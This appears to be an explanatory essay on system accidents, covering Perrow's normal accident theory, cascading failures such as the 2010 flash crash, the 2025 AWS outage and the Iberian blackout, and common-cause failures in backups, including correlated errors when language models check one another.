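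The claim that accidents are inevitable follows easily from the premise that nothing is perfect, but we can learn little from it about how safe a system can become. Perrow also made a stronger claim, that in complex and tightly coupled systems extra effort soon stops helping because each new safeguard adds parts and connections. Leveson and colleagues agree that backup equipment has this problem, but point out that engineers have other methods, which are usually cheaper and work better. A plant can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one or remove connections it does not need. Even colour-coded plugs that fit only the right sockets make wiring errors less likely without making the system harder to understand. Perrow himself observed that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine.

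His category of normal accidents is also much narrower than its reputation suggests. He excluded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. In his view, all four were clearly avoidable, and designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in each. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, added the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico to the list of management failures. He wrote that complexity and coupling had contributed to the Fukushima accident but had not caused it.

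His definition in that essay requires that everyone try very hard to be safe, and Three Mile Island does not clearly meet that requirement. Two weeks before the accident, the plant had taken three backup feedwater pumps out of service, violating federal regulations, and Perrow himself thought the company's staff "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents". He thought even a careful company would eventually have had an accident there. He may be right, but the accident cannot prove what would have happened at a better-run plant.

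His forecast has a similar problem. Perrow says that in 1984 he expected a major disaster at a nuclear plant within a decade, and Chernobyl followed two years later. He was right about the danger, but under his own classification Chernobyl was a preventable kind of accident.

### Whether to abandon dangerous systems

Perrow concluded that society should abandon some systems, sharply scale them back, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He favored abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons. In his view, an accident justified abandoning a system only if the system could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, and redesign was impractical. He therefore did not propose closing universities, although their interactions are complex.

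Redesigning a system to make it safer can also make it less efficient or less profitable. Perrow reported that Canada's reactors were said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. American utilities had taken a small reactor design from the navy and enlarged it beyond the size he considered safe, to produce cheaper electricity. Babcock & Wilcox's fast-boiling steam generators let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which was a commercial advantage. After Three Mile Island, the company had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

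Loose coupling can cause trouble too. In his 1981 article, Perrow noted that American nuclear plants were only loosely connected, which protected each plant from disturbances at the others but also hindered warnings from passing between them. This is why operators at Three Mile Island did not hear about Davis-Besse's experience in time. But if every plant had received every report, operators might have had too many to absorb.

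The argument for abandonment also depends on what would replace the system. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* quotes Perrow's proposal to use solar power or safe coal-fired plants, which he thought had no potential for catastrophe. The review criticizes him for giving only a few pages to gradual harm such as pollution, which falls outside his definition of an accident. This gap is serious because replacing a nuclear plant with a coal plant removes a small risk of sudden disaster but adds steady damage to people's health, and a theory of accidents gives no way to judge which is worse.

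### Does the chart match the record?

Leveson and colleagues compared the chart with the safety records of real industries. They argued that if Perrow was right, industries in the complex and tightly coupled quarter should have more accidents than the rest. But in more than 60 years nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon, and commercial aircraft had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining sits lower on the chart, yet it has a long history of deadly accidents. They also objected that the chart places manufacturing among the safest systems, even though oil refineries and chemical plants are dangerous. The chemical plant example is unfair, because Perrow listed chemical plants separately from manufacturing and put them in the same quarter as nuclear plants.

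Perrow's writings contain a good reply to the rest of this objection. The chart is meant to predict system accidents, and he thought that most accidents in mines and factories were preventable component failures. Far more people can therefore die in mines than in airline accidents without contradicting him. But testing the prediction requires first sorting accidents into the two types. Leveson and colleagues note that Perrow's definitions distinguish the types only by whether people could have anticipated the sequence of failures. Investigators can disagree about that even after a thorough inquiry, as Three Mile Island shows.

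He also argued that catastrophes are rare because they require several unlucky conditions at once. A large release of poisonous gas kills thousands of people only if many people live nearby, the wind blows toward them, and nobody warns them. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly but happened in more fortunate circumstances. A chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, so few workers were there and most of the townspeople were away shopping. System accidents may therefore be much more common than disasters.

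This reply shifts the debate to near misses, which are hard to interpret. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than the more optimistic theory of high-reliability organisations. Leveson and colleagues admire the study but observe that readers could take the same cases as proof of either luck or strong defences.

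Comparing industries also mixes up the likelihood of an accident with the harm it can do. Perrow thought that bakeries were safe because their interactions were linear. Leveson and colleagues answer that even a bakery with a very complicated process would be in no danger of a large explosion or a toxic leak, because it does not contain enough energy or poison. A fair comparison would be between systems with similar hazards, such as two designs for the same chemical plant.

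They find the two central terms too vague for such a comparison. Perrow lists many features of complexity but gives no rule for combining them, and he doesn't properly define coupling. In his 1981 article he described parts as "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as though the terms were equivalent, but he later treated them as independent properties. In engineering, coupling usually means the degree and type of dependence between parts, so it is part of what makes a system complex.

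The strongest objection is that Perrow gave each industry a single place on the chart. Nuclear plants differ greatly, for example in the boiling times of their steam generators. Leveson and colleagues suggest that he was misled by the American nuclear industry, where one basic design had long been mandatory. Perrow classified space missions as tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues say that spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. They also argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with limited, controlled handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it became dangerous.

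Perrow agreed about air traffic control, writing that it had been more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. But this explanation makes his theory harder to test. If a dangerous system has few accidents, a defender of the theory can say it must have become more loosely coupled, then look for evidence of the change. Perrow admitted in a footnote to his book that he might have placed systems on the chart partly by their accident records, and that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity". He recommended testing the scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts.

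Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that it does not appear possible to disprove normal accident theory. However long a system has run without a normal accident, it may have one tomorrow. Analysts can also draw a system's boundary in different places, so the same event can count as a normal accident under one definition but not another. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory to designers and operators because, even if it is a truism, society does not behave as though it were true.

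### Attempts to measure complexity and coupling

The best evidence comes from comparing systems within one industry, because their hazards are similar and the researcher can rate each design separately. Few people have tried this, but Frederick Wolf did in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), using a sample of 36 American refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997.

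Wolf described each refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. Where pipes and processes meet, operators monitor and control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. He counted the possible states of each quantity and multiplied the counts together. The product, his index, is the largest number of states the refinery could be in. Suppose a very small refinery has two processes with three of these points each, and operators monitor flow, pressure and temperature at every point, which makes 18 quantities. If each quantity can be low, normal or high, the index is 3¹⁸, or about 387 million. One more point would add three quantities and multiply the index by 27.

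He judged coupling by the type of process. He rated refineries that run continuously as tightly coupled because they have little slack and must perform their steps in a fixed order. Refineries that work in batches have more freedom over timing and sequence. Sammarco, summarizing the study in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), reports that the complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions.

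This result supports Perrow, and it avoids the circularity of his chart because Wolf derived complexity from the design of each refinery. But the index counts possible states regardless of whether the quantities affect one another. Two refineries with the same equipment would receive the same score even if one consisted of well-separated modules and the other had many hidden connections. The index also rises with every unit a refinery adds. A larger refinery has more pipes and valves that can leak, so part of the effect could come from size. A release, fire or explosion may also result from a single broken part, so the outcomes Wolf counted were not all system accidents.

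A larger study, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), covered 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its accidental releases of hazardous substances (p = 0.01). A relationship at least this strong would appear in about 1 in 100 such samples if the two were unrelated. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, two refineries with the same equipment can differ in coupling because only one has spare staff, time and parts.

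Sammarco, an engineer at a US government laboratory for mining safety, tried to measure complexity in computer-controlled systems. He drew a system's requirements as a network, with an arrow between two variables if one depended on the other. One of his 15 measures was the number of independent paths through the network, which equals the number of arrows minus the number of variables, plus two. Four variables in a single chain have three arrows and therefore one path. If a designer adds four more arrows between the same variables, the number of paths rises to five, a change that Wolf's index misses.

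Thirty-two people then carried out tasks on a simulated lighting system. Each used a more complex and a less complex version and rated how predictable the system was, how easily they could observe what it was doing, and how usable it was. All three ratings fell as complexity rose, and five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings. The experiment supports Perrow's claim that complex interactions make a system harder for its operators to understand. It did not measure coupling, and no accidents occurred, so it cannot show how much this difficulty adds to the risk of an accident.

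### From industries to designs

Perrow's theory holds up best as a claim about individual designs. Hidden interactions make trouble harder to foresee and diagnose, and a lack of slack leaves less time to correct a wrong diagnosis. Leveson and colleagues call his identification of these two properties a substantial and important contribution, and say engineers already try to reduce both. A related paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about whether people can deal with the difficulties it describes. The evidence supports that criticism, since the refinery studies link design and resources to the number of accidents but do not show a limit below which careful designers cannot reduce the risk.

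Perrow's theory also explains little about many of the worst accidents. SINTEF cites the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who found that most recent major accidents had causes other than a mismatch between a system's properties and its degree of centralisation. SINTEF applied the theory to a collision between two trains at Åsta in Norway in 2000 and found that it fit poorly. The railway was tightly coupled, since trains on the same track cannot swerve, but its interactions were mostly linear. People already knew that trains sometimes passed red signals and that this could cause a disaster on a single track. The line had no automatic system to stop such trains, and the traffic controllers had no effective way to contact the crews.

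A sound assessment of a system's design may no longer hold in an emergency. The psychologist Karl Weick argued that complexity and coupling can both increase during a crisis. His example was the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife. The airport was crowded, visibility was poor, and controllers had to handle very large aircraft on a narrow runway. Misunderstandings between the tower and the crews then made the situation even harder to control.

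SINTEF found the same pattern in a 2004 blowout at Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform. The people who planned the work on the well had not considered it particularly complex or dangerous. After losing control of the well, the crew had to infer what was happening underground from vague signs, until someone noticed large amounts of gas rising through the sea. They needed heavy drilling mud to stop the flow, but a supply ship delivering it might have ignited the gas. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud into the well, but they had shut it down to avoid causing an explosion. Nobody had anticipated this combination of problems, although the industry works hard to analyse risks and prepare for emergencies.

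## How small disturbances grow into system-wide failures

At Three Mile Island and Snorre A, the trouble stayed within one installation. In a network such as a power grid, a stock market or a large group of computers, one failure can cause others, which cause still more, in a chain that engineers call a cascade. The size of a cascade may depend little on the size of the disturbance that started it.

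### A simple model of cascades

Suppose each failure directly causes r further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If each failure causes an average of r more, a single failure leads to an average total, counting the first, of 2 failures when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until no parts are left to fail.

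The expected size of a cascade grows fastest when r, the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, is just below 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the expected total, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 50. Operators who judge the system by its ordinary faults would hardly notice r approaching 1. If failures cause one another independently and at random, the chance that the first one causes no others is e⁻ʳ, which only falls from 41% to 37% as r rises from 0.9 to 0.99, even though the average cascade becomes ten times as large.

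Tight coupling raises r because the system has little slack to absorb a failure. The model's main weakness is that it treats r as fixed. When a power line fails, for example, its load moves to other lines and pushes them closer to their limits, so r can rise during the cascade.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated together and traced the crash to one large sale made when traders were already nervous. They published their final findings that September in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

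At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. This rule made sense only if heavy trading meant that many people wanted to buy.

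High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume even though few new buyers had arrived, and the higher volume caused the program to sell faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

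The branching model gives a rough idea of how this loop could grow. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands ten more times within a minute. That makes 11 trades, and 9% of 11 is 0.99, so each sale leads the program to sell about one more contract in the next minute. If each contract changed hands only four more times, r would be 0.45 and the effect would soon fade. Other automated systems that react to one another's output, including AI agents, could form similar loops.

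The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The pause had broken the feedback loop, even though the program that triggered it kept selling until about 2:51.

During the 2010 flash crash, a pause in trading of E-mini stock-index futures did not protect individual shares, because many automated traders had already withdrawn from the market. The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, which slowed trading in some shares. But CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that orders then moved to other venues, possibly with fewer buyers, where prices kept falling. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, sold for one cent at 2:47:54 p.m., more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. Across the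 market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40 p.m., and the trading venues later cancelled them.

The sale that triggered the crash was modest, at 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was being carried out. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures exchange's trading records, found a large but brief imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, since they had traded in the same way on the three previous days. That is compatible with the regulators' account, because a strategy that is harmless in a calm market can speed up a fall when buyers are scarce.

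### Failures that outlast their cause

The E-mini recovered within minutes of the pause, but a computer service can stay broken long after the original fault has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure. It differs from ordinary overload, in which performance recovers once the outside shock disappears (Haeberlen, 2025, *Modeling Metastability*).

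A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second might normally receive 800. If a brief fault stops it from answering and clients retry each request twice, the load rises to 2,400 requests a second. When the fault ends, the service can again handle 1,000 requests a second, and its users still want only 800. Whether the service recovers depends on how it handles the excess requests.

If the service instantly rejects the requests it cannot handle, it recovers. It answers 1,000 of the first 2,400 requests, so fewer clients need to try again. Over the next three rounds, the load falls to about 1,540, 1,180 and then 940 requests, which is within the service's capacity.

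Now suppose the service queues the excess and handles requests in order of arrival, while clients give up on each attempt after one second. The queue grows by 1,400 requests a second. In less than a second it contains more than 1,000, so every new request will wait more than a second and its client will give up. The service works at full capacity, but all its answers arrive too late, so every client keeps retrying and the load stays at 2,400 requests a second.

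Engineers can end the overload by discarding the queue and cutting new requests below 333 a second, so that three attempts at each fit within the service's capacity. To do this, they have to temporarily turn away more than half the users, even though the service can normally handle all of them.

The figure of 333 new requests is also the threshold below which the service would eventually recover without help. Between 333 and 1,000, it runs well until a large enough disturbance starts the loop. Its normal performance looks the same in both ranges, and staying below 333 would leave two thirds of its capacity idle. The retries and the queue are both sensible features, since retries recover requests lost to a momentary glitch and a queue absorbs short bursts of traffic.

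The examples in the 2021 paper were simplified versions of failures at Facebook. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports from other organisations and attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures. The idea predates the 2021 paper. Brooker (2021), an engineer who writes about large computer systems, welcomed that paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

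Engineers can look for a feedback loop they suspect. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and small working imitations of a service to predict when the service is vulnerable. But Bronson and colleagues considered building systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has yet identified to be an open problem.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

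AWS rents computing power to other companies, so its failures can disable many services at once. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trigger to an empty entry in DNS, the internet's address book.

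One program, the DNS Planner, regularly produced plans containing new lists of addresses for DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, independently applied these plans. Before starting, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one in use. This was safe only if nothing important changed before it finished.

That night, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. While it was working, a second one applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its outdated one, which the second Enactor's clean-up deleted because it was so old. That deletion removed every address for the database in the region and left the records in a state that blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

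Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am, two hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. The disruption continued for almost 12 more hours because the first failure had started a loop in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers.

EC2's management program holds a lease on each physical server, which it renews by checking the server every few minutes. These checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the outage. Virtual computers that were already running kept running, but a server without a lease could not accept new ones. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out, which added new attempts to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The mechanism is the same as in the overloaded service example, with lease renewals instead of user requests.

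AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation. After trying several other remedies, engineers began at 4:14 am to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines that ran the management program. The restarts cleared those machines' queues, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease.

The delay had also created a backlog in the system that sends network settings to new virtual computers. Some of these computers went into service before their settings arrived and failed automatic health checks. The results alternated between failure and success, so the automation repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back. This increased the load on the checking system, and engineers turned off part of the automation at 9:36 am. EC2 returned to normal at 1:50 pm.

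AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the DNS timing fault. It also announced new tests of the lease recovery process and a limit on incoming work based on queue length. The limit would help against many possible triggers, whereas fixing the fault removes only one.

### Designs tuned to expected trouble

Amazon's engineers ran three Enactors so that updates would continue if one failed, but the outage came from an interaction between two of them. In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle proposed a general theory of such trade-offs, called highly optimised tolerance. They claimed that designing a system to withstand expected disturbances makes it fragile to unexpected ones.

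Protecting a system against expected disturbances can make it more vulnerable to unexpected ones. In a simple model of a forest, each spark burns every tree the fire can reach, and firebreaks limit the damage. Suppose a strip of forest has 120 plots, and its owner can afford five firebreaks, which divide it into six blocks. If the blocks are equal, every fire burns 20 plots. Knowing that 90% of sparks land in the western half, the owner instead makes four blocks of 15 plots there and two blocks of 30 in the east. The average fire now burns only 16.5 plots. But if the weather changes and 90% of sparks land in the east, the average rises to 28.5, compared with 20 for equal blocks.

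Carlson and Doyle also showed that this kind of tuning can produce losses that follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The sizes of real blackouts and forest fires roughly follow this pattern. This match is weak evidence for the theory, because a branching process with r close to 1 also produces a power law without a designer.

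Some large failures do not fit the theory. On 18 May 2025, North Macedonia had a blackout after its grid ran above the 420-kilovolt (kV) limit for its main lines. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that the high voltage disconnected all the transformers between those lines and the 110 kV network. The grid was operating beyond a defined limit, so the cause was not an unusual disturbance that a finely tuned design had left out.

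### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Three weeks earlier, on 28 April, a much larger blackout had cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. It lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first to spread through excessive voltage. The panel of 49 experts found several interacting causes and no single root cause.

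Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between electrical equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a power line absorbs reactive power overall when it is heavily loaded and supplies it when lightly loaded.

In the half hour before the blackout, the grid oscillated twice. The first oscillation ran from 12:03 to 12:08, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a familiar type in which power swings between distant parts of Europe. Operators in Spain and France followed a shared protocol, reconnecting lines and reducing Spain's exports. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

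These measures stopped the oscillations, but each line now carried less power and so absorbed less reactive power. The voltage rose but stayed within the permitted range.

From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in less than a minute. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that the plants therefore absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power. As the voltage rose, protection systems began to disconnect equipment.

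| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
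| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, more than the earlier reduction in output had removed. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further at other plants, which also disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power. Each round of disconnections made the next more likely, so r rose as the cascade went on.

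The usual measurements gave little warning. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within the limits. Protective relays often respond to the voltage inside a plant or on the other side of a transformer, which grid operators may not see. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reprints part of the expert report, adds that the voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of its reference level for only 16 seconds, while a formal voltage violation requires more than 30 seconds.

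The automatic defence plans fit Carlson and Doyle's theory well. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. In that case, disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the 472-page report, the plans worked as designed but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Bialek says that disconnecting customers made the cascade worse, because it removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and left the lines even more lightly loaded.

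Nothing stopped the cascade within Spain and Portugal. It did not spread further because the lines to France disconnected. Operators later rebuilt the grid using power from France and Morocco, along with plants that could start without outside power.

Other causes look more like neglect than a result of finely tuned design. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV in some circumstances, but some generators were allowed to disconnect above that same level. Some plants had set their protection to act earlier than the rules allowed. Several conventional power stations provided less voltage control than they should have, and faced no financial penalty for it. Staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. When the voltage began to rise, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

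Bialek calls the interaction between the oscillations and voltage control "overlooked", but also says the rise in voltage was not unexpected. Portugal already required its renewable plants to help control voltage, and it had no voltage problems before the collapse in Spain brought its grid down. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the recommended solutions "already technologically deployable".

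Albustami and Taha have since developed a way to look for such cascades in advance. For each possible event, their method calculates whether the voltage at any plant's relay would pass its limit before the controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a grid with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the relays' response time. On a real grid, missing data would make the method less conclusive. Operators could barely monitor Spain's small rooftop solar systems, and the panel could not establish why some of the small wind and solar plants had shut down in the final minute.

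## Why backups and automatic safeguards fail together

The relays that disconnected Spain's power plants protected each plant separately, but they acted within seconds of one another because the same rise in voltage reached them all. A shared cause can also disable a system and its backup, as when identical software shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Even if only a small share of failures have a common cause, they can cancel most of the benefit of a backup.

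### The arithmetic of backups

Suppose a pump fails once in every 1,000 times a plant needs it, and an identical pump stands by. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in every million times. The second pump doubles the cost but makes a complete failure 1,000 times rarer. Making a single pump that reliable would be far harder, so adding a backup seems like good value.

Now suppose that a share b of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable both, such as a power cut or a mistake by the mechanic who services them. If p is the chance that a pump fails, then

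P(both fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

Suppose each of two pumps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and 5% of those failures come from causes that disable both pumps. Both pumps would then fail about 51 times in a million, with shared causes accounting for 50 of those failures and independent ones for 0.9. That is about fifty times the rate for fully independent pumps. A third pump would only reduce the total to about 50, because the shared causes would disable it too.

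Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace this model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. A checklist in an international safety standard sets b between 1% and 10% for sensors, and between 0.5% and 5% for the units that process their signals. Critics find the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary. The model is also crude, since it assumes that a shared cause always disables every part. *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reported that most of the recent risk studies of nuclear plants had found that common causes contributed significantly to the risk of core damage.

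A common-cause failure needs both a fault and a link that carries it to several parts. If a technician calibrates two pressure sensors wrongly, the fault is the mistake, and the link is that one person calibrated both. Engineers can reduce mistakes, or they can break the link by having different people calibrate the sensors, separating the parts physically, or using different designs. But they have to find a link before they can break it. Two sensors of different makes may still take their readings through one pipe connection, and if solids block it, both can give wrong readings.

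### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

An exact copy of a program doesn't protect against its faults, because the copy has them too. N-version programming is meant to solve this by having several teams write their own versions of the program separately. The computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests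 before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases. If the failures were independent, we would expect only about 126 such cases given the programs' individual failure rates. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

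The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One part of the task was to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. A program could check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the others and zero if it lies at the end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The specification was clear, and the shared faults the researchers analysed first all appeared at both universities, so the programmers seem to have independently made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

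The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students blamed the student programmers' casual way of working and argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted the wrong thing, because voting fails when programs go wrong on the same input, even if different faults are responsible. The critics had not published the data needed to test whether their programs failed independently. A NASA team that included one of the critics later ran 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that failures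 were independent. A better process might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had not shown that it eliminates them.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

AI developers often use one language model to check the output of another. This works well only if the checker tends to be right where the other model is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a separate leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

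Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of the agreement may come from especially plausible wrong options, or from mistakes in the answer key. A plausible wrong option is still a problem when one model checks another, because a checker that chooses the same option will approve the error. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

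The mathematics is similar to that of the pumps. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 3.7%. Choosing a less similar checker might lower the correlation to 0.2 and the shared error rate to 2.8%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.3 would lower the shared error rate to 1.7%, so improving accuracy can reduce shared errors more than choosing a less similar checker.

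Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 models whose internal numbers are public. With one method of reading the models' judgements from those numbers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, though that share depends partly on how many false claims a test contains.

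A consistency check can detect some errors that models share, even when the right answers are unknown. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share at least one error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been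 independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that even on mathematics problems, which have clearer answers, all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 problems. No vote among the models' answers could have solved those problems. The rate of shared failure, 5.2%, is more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the number of problems is small.

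Majority voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models' errors also overlap in forecasting, although the evidence comes from older models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

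A second model is therefore most informative when it disagrees with the first. Developers who want to rely on the two models' agreement need to test that pair on questions with known answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to become more independent.

### When a safeguard causes harm

A safeguard can fail to act when there is danger, or act when there is none. Protecting against one error can make the other more likely. Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 dangers, gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 safe occasions, and errs independently of the others.

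| The safeguard acts when | Missed per million dangers | False actions per million safe occasions |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor signals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors signals | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both of two sensors signal | 1,999 | 1 |
| At least two of three sensors signal | 3 | 3 |

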